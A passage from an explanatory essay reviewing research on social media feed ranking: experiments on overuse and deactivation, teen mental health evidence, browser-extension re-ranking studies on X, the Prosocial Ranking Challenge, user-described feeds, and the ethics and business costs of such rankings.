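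One group earned $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over 20 days. They used the apps 56 minutes a day (39%) less than the control group, and still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming, because using them less at first made people want them less later.

Another group received software that let them set their own daily limits, and they were not paid to use it. Over twelve weeks, their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People who used their phones only as much as they wanted would have had no reason to set limits. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song combined the results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

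The fall in use is solid evidence, but the 31% depends on the model's assumptions. The participants were adults who had answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Most importantly, the experiment treated each app as a whole, and some of the apps were web browsers, which have no single feed. The experiment supports Kaley's claim that people can use these products more than they want to, but it does not show that ranking is the reason.

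There is less evidence on single features. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2024), Schaffner and colleagues found that people watched less each day after turning autoplay off. Facebook and Instagram users also spent less time on the chronological feeds that Meta tested, so ranking seems to keep people there longer. People may be glad to have spent some of that extra time.

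### Quitting social media

Researchers have separately studied whether all this use makes people unhappy. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Deactivation freed about an hour a day and improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move the median person to about the 54th percentile.

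A larger pair of experiments before the 2020 election, with more than 35,000 people, found smaller effects. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only one week. For Instagram the improvement was 0.04 standard deviations, and it came mainly from women under 25.

In the federal litigation, plaintiffs cite an internal Meta study from 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The plaintiffs allege that Meta abandoned the research because of this result, while Meta says the study was flawed. People in such studies know that they have quit, and may report feeling better partly because they expect to.

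A review of 27 experiments by Ferguson (2024) found an average benefit of about 0.09 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who believe that social media harms teenagers, objected that he had included studies in which people gave up social media for only a day or so and might have been missing it. They argue that longer breaks bring clearer benefits. Their criticism is reasonable, but the large six-week experiments still found small average effects.

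### Teenagers' mental health

Nearly all of these experiments involved adults, but the lawsuits are about children. Evidence on children comes mostly from surveys, which make it hard to tell whether social media harms children or unhappy children spend more time on it.

In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. They found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied in 2022 that this analysis combined social media with television and computers, and girls with boys. For girls' social media use alone, they found correlations of up to about 0.2.

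The difference between these numbers is smaller than it sounds. If use and symptoms both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.06 means that 52% of the half of teenagers who use social media more have above-average symptoms, compared with 48% of the half who use it less. With a correlation of 0.2, the figures are 56% and 44%. The second gap would matter a great deal across a whole country if social media caused it, but neither correlation can establish that.

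Following the same children over time gives slightly better evidence about cause. Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked almost 12,000 American children for three years from the age of 9 or 10. When children used social media more than they usually did, slightly more depressive symptoms tended to follow a year later. More depressive symptoms than usual did not predict more social media use a year later, which counts against the idea that depression was driving the use. A third factor, such as bullying at school, could still have caused both.

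The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2023 that research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Social media could still seriously harm some adolescents. Davis and Goldfield found some evidence for this in a trial with distressed people aged 17 to 25. Those who cut their social media use to an hour a day for three weeks had less depression and anxiety than those who carried on as usual.

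### Is the ranking to blame?

The best evidence that social media can damage young people's mental health comes from a time when platforms hardly used recommenders. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges that did not yet have it. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook introduced its News Feed only in September 2006, so students were mostly looking at one another's profiles. Braghieri and colleagues think that unfavourable comparisons with other students explain much of the effect.

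| What changed | Average effect | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook arrived at a college, 2004–2006 | Mental health 0.085 SD worse | A social network with little or no ranking |
| People left Facebook for four weeks, 2018 | Well-being 0.09 SD better | Facebook as a whole |
| People left Facebook for six weeks, 2020 | Emotional state 0.06 SD better | Facebook as a whole |
| People left Instagram for six weeks, 2020 | Emotional state 0.04 SD better | Instagram as a whole |
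| X users switched to the ranked feed, 2023 | No measurable change in well-being | Ranking |
| Facebook adopted meaningful social interactions, 2018 | No difference in well-being | One ranking against another |

The last two rows don't show that the recommender is harmless. If an hour a day of Facebook lowers well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and ranking accounts for a fifth of that hour, then ranking would lower it by about 0.02. An experiment would need roughly 48,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and the X experiment had about 5,000 in total. The estimate also assumes that every minute does equal harm, which is doubtful, since Lena's minutes on dieting videos are probably worse for her than her minutes on football.

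Meta's settlement with the states might produce better evidence about teenagers. Florida and New Mexico did not join, so if Meta left its apps unchanged there, researchers could compare teenagers in those states with teenagers elsewhere. But Meta may make the changes everywhere. Even if it doesn't, the changes limit several features together, so the comparison would leave the effect of the ranking as uncertain as Kaley's verdict did.

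## Feeds re-ranked by users' stated wishes or by chosen values

Researchers can test the effects of ranking more directly by changing only the order of posts than by having people quit Facebook for a month. People who quit also lose their friends' photos and their notifications, so those experiments can't isolate the effect of ranking. Researchers used to need a platform's help to reorder a feed, but they can now do it with browser extensions. They have used these to demote hostile posts, promote posts that both political parties might value, and add news. Another group asked people to describe the feed they wanted and then built it.

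### Changing a feed inside the browser

*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains how researchers can re-rank X feeds using a browser extension that participants install. When a participant opens X, the extension intercepts the batch of posts that X sends and passes it to the researchers' server. A model there scores each post, for example for hostility, and the server returns the batch in a new order. The page then shows the posts as if X had chosen that order. Scoring takes a moment, so researchers delay the control group's feed by the same amount.

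The extension can move a post down fairly easily by holding it back until the person has scrolled far enough, perhaps another 100 posts. Moving posts up is harder because the extension receives only what X has already selected. If X selected for engagement, there may be few calm posts to promote. Researchers can add posts from other participants' feeds or from accounts they monitor, but a post that made sense in one feed may be confusing in another.

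The extensions don't work in phone apps, where most social media use takes place. They also change feeds only for scattered individuals, so, like Facebook's test of meaningful social interactions, they can't show how a new ranking would affect what politicians write.

### Moving hostile posts on X

The same group tried the method on X in the summer of 2024, during the American presidential campaign. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues describe the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), an earlier version of the paper *Science* published in 2025. They recruited Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of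 the eight counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The experiment lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. For the first three days, the extension only observed. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants, and for others it added hostile posts that matched their own politics. Each group had its own control group. Participants rated the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), both in short surveys inside the feed and the day after the experiment.

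| Difference from control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The effects on warmth are statistically significant but imprecise. Moving hostile posts down could have increased warmth by anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 points. By the final survey, there was no significant difference in emotions.

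Adding hostile posts had about as much effect as moving them down, even though it changed the feed much less. If a tenth of a feed is hostile, readers whose hostile posts were moved down saw about nine fewer in every hundred posts, while readers in the other group saw two or three more. Each added post therefore seemed to have more effect than each demoted one, though the margins of error are too wide to be sure. This may be because the added posts all suited the reader's own side, whereas the demoted ones included attacks on it.

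Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found that neither a chronological feed nor fewer posts from like-minded sources affected polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues argue that such changes are too broad because they don't target the posts that make people dislike each other. Their own method, which ranks those posts lower, had already worked on a fixed set of posts outside a live platform. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), people who saw the re-ranked feed scored about 69 on a measure of partisan animosity, compared with 75 for people who saw an engagement-based feed.

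The researchers compare the effect on X to the amount that hostility between American parties rose over about three years. This conveys the size of the effect but may make it sound more lasting than it is. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, a summary for the publisher of *Science*, notes that nobody knows whether the effects persist.

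A feed can also change what people believe about one another. An experiment reported by Northwestern University (2026) compared an engagement-based feed with one that diversified how extreme the posts were. People with the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. The diversified feed showed people less toxic content and made their estimates more accurate.

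### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment with more people. The team invited researchers to propose rankings that might improve relations between political groups, and a panel of academics judged the entries. The team tested three of the proposals and two rankings of its own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these rankings to participants' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings. The analysis covers 9,386 people.

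| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives depart from type | Not significant |
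| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 sources, matched to the user's interests | −0.044 SD |

The second ranking shows how little separates this approach from ordinary recommendation. Models trained on human ratings give each post scores for several qualities, and a formula combines them:

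Score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Persuasion" here apparently means tactics such as stirring up outrage. For example, a thoughtful post that ends in an insult might score 0.6 for bridging, 0.2 for persuasion and 0.7 for toxicity, while a duller but polite one scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The first post ranks higher on bridging alone, but under the full formula the polite post scores 0.30 and the first 0.15. People had to choose the weights, as at Facebook and X. The formula moved each post by about 30% of the length of its batch, or 15 places in a batch of 50.

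Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move the median person down to about the 49th percentile. The gap in people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other party's support for it. Even Add News didn't improve people's knowledge of the news, although the test used only five headlines in each survey.

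People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from two of the rankings, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts people didn't follow, and Stray and colleagues suggest that these may have displaced posts people valued. The ranking that demoted toxic posts did not significantly worsen people's experiences, so it has the best results of the five.

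The fall in polarisation could be due to chance. The team tested ten main outcomes, so even if the rankings had no effect, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result (assuming the tests were independent). Three outcomes were significant, which is hard to attribute to luck, but the polarisation result met only the 5% standard. All five rankings appeared to lower polarisation, but the researchers compared them all with the same control group, so a chance rise in that group's polarisation could have produced all five falls.

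Many participants also dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 3,739 answered the last survey, while the team had planned for up to about 12,000. The researchers found no sign that any one ranking led more people to drop out, so the dropouts probably did not bias the comparison, but they made it less precise. The best reason to believe the result is that it resembles the result of the experiment on X, although that experiment measured only warmth towards the other party.

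The effect still appeared in the final survey, in January 2025, after participants had used the new rankings for three or four months, so it did not vanish once the novelty wore off. Nobody measured whether it lasted after the rankings stopped.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because it would then reach phones and give publishers and politicians a reason to write more constructive posts. That is plausible, but people also learn to imitate whatever a ranking rewards. The team had to drop a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly responded to comment length. If a platform had used it, people could have gained reach by padding their posts.

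### Interviewing people about the feed they want

All of these rankings apply values that researchers chose. Language models can sort posts according to a written description, which makes it possible to ask users instead. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, think the main obstacle is that people leave out much of what matters to them. Someone who wants baseball news may forget to name the sport and get a feed full of football.

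The researchers recruited 400 Americans and asked each to describe a feed in their own words. Half then answered questions from an AI interviewer about the feed's purpose, the topics it should cover, and the tone and quality of the posts. The other half wrote a second description with a list of similar things to consider. GPT-5 used each description to filter and rank up to 20,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Participants then saw the feeds from their first and second descriptions side by side, in random order.

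| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written with guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview produced a reliable improvement, but the written guidance did not. People liked 50% of the posts in their first feed and 56% in their interview feed, and the share they disliked fell from 28% to 22%. Many people who wrote a second description barely changed it from the first, and some could hardly tell the two feeds apart.

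People who preferred their first feed often complained that the interview had made the new one repetitive. The more qualities people asked for, the fewer posts had them all. One person wanted posts about *Star Wars* and got fewer after the interview, apparently because the other requirements diluted that one. A larger supply of posts might solve this.

The interview also made people harder to please, and they rated the posts in their first feed lower than the other group rated theirs. Participants often adopted the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them, so the interview helped form their preferences as well as record them. A platform that ran the interview could influence the answers through the examples it chose, much as the bookshop assistant steered people towards sponsored titles.

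The study took about 40 minutes and measured only first impressions. People may also have recognised the feed they had worked harder on and rated it generously. Maria might ask an interviewer for a jazz feed and still not open it on a tired evening. To find out whether people would use the feeds they ask for, researchers would have to let them try those feeds for months.

Most people may never need to write a description of the feed they want, because they can adopt one that someone else has built, as Bluesky allows. People build these feeds with tools such as Skyfeed, which assembles a feed from blocks of rules, and Graze, which can also use a language model to classify posts. Popowski and colleagues report that tens of thousands of these feeds are available and that some have tens of thousands of users. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes another tool, by Kolluri and colleagues, that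 lets people re-rank their feeds in real time by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

Choosing a feed gives users more control than pressing a button such as TikTok's "not interested", because the platform can't quietly give viewing time more weight than the user's choice. But choosing a feed takes more effort, and the popularity of a few feeds doesn't show how many people would make that effort or benefit from it.

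### Who chooses the values

The hostility score used on X was based on eight attitudes that political scientists had listed as threats to democracy. Few people would defend partisan violence, but someone might reasonably oppose bipartisanship, for example by arguing that a bill is so unjust that their party should refuse to negotiate. That argument alone wouldn't get a post demoted, because a post had to express four of the eight attitudes. Still, a movement with good reasons for anger would probably lose more reach than one content with the status quo.

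The Prosocial Ranking Challenge involved more people in the decision, but nearly all of them were researchers. Fifteen academics judged the entries, and several of them also co-authored the paper. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped fund the two rankings that used its own classifiers. One of these was among the two rankings in the trial that clearly reduced polarisation. The researchers registered their planned analysis in advance, which limits how much a funder's interests could affect the results, but not how much they could affect which rankings were tested.

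Smaller design choices also affect the rankings. Challenging Stereotypes rejected posts that were too pessimistic, frivolous or partisan, using cut-offs that its team set by labelling examples themselves. Diverse Approval used a language model to estimate what average Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. The team did not systematically check these estimates against the opinions of real party supporters, so the score's accuracy is unknown. The score also gives no separate weight to people outside the two parties.

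Letting users choose avoids imposing researchers' values on them, but it may lose much of the benefit. In the simulated timeline of tweets that people said they wanted, attacks on the other party remained about as common as before. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that people could use custom feeds to avoid news or surround themselves with misinformation.

A platform could combine the two approaches by letting people choose their topics and tone while limiting a few kinds of content for everyone. It would then have to publicly defend a short list of limits instead of a score that affects every political post.

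### Can a well-meant ranking manipulate people?

Whether a ranking manipulates people depends partly on whether it is covert and whether they would endorse it. The X experiment was partly covert, because participants had agreed to let researchers alter their feeds but did not know whether they would see more or fewer toxic posts. Afterwards, 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that users basically can't notice the re-ranking. She also stressed that the team had removed no posts, because of concerns about censorship.

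Re-ranking feeds to change how people feel is acceptable in an experiment because the participants consent. If a platform did this to all its users without telling them, the influence would be covert, and the remaining question would be whether they would endorse it. Many would be glad to feel less angry. But participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge also felt cooler towards their own party, which the polarisation index counts as an improvement. A committed party member might see that as a loss and object to a company causing it in secret.

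Defenders can argue that leaving the feed alone isn't neutral, because every ranking influences people, including one based on engagement. That is a good reason to consider alternatives, but not to hide them from users. People who saw more hostile posts became colder towards the other party by about as much as people who saw fewer became warmer. A platform owner could use the same technique to increase hostility during an election, and most users probably wouldn't notice that either.

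Telling people about the ranking might weaken its effect. In the British experiment with a persuasive chatbot, people who saw its instructions changed their views only half as much. Demoting hostile posts may lose less of its effect, because it removes a source of irritation rather than making an argument that people can discount once they know its purpose. Researchers could test this by telling some participants exactly what the ranking does and letting them switch it off. If most of them kept it on and still became less hostile, it would be hard to call the ranking manipulative.

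### What it costs a platform

Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on visits, likes, reposts or time spent on X, and concluded that any effect was probably small, but their figures don't justify that confidence. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, 16% lower than the control group's 4.96%, and reposted 0.46%, 38% lower than the control group's 0.74%. These differences could be due to chance, but they would matter a great deal to a platform if they were real. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, an article on the version in *Science*, reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

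Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, hid toxic posts altogether on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Users spent less time on these platforms and saw fewer advertisements. According to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), they made up for some of the lost time on other platforms, such as Reddit. Their own posts also became less toxic. A platform that hid toxic posts would therefore show fewer advertisements and lose some of its users' time to competitors.

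The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had more mixed results. On average, its rankings reduced daily use by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms don't always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business. X's existing ranking may not have maximised the time people spent there, which would have left room for the increase. The system X published in 2023 ranked posts by a weighted sum of several predicted reactions, not by the total time people would spend on the platform.

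More time on X doesn't mean that people preferred the new feeds, particularly as they reported slightly worse experiences across the three platforms. Not every ranking increased time on X, and Diverse Approval reduced it. On Facebook, at least some of the loss would probably be permanent. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time recovered within three months, but the Facebook loss was measured in an experiment that ran for longer than that.
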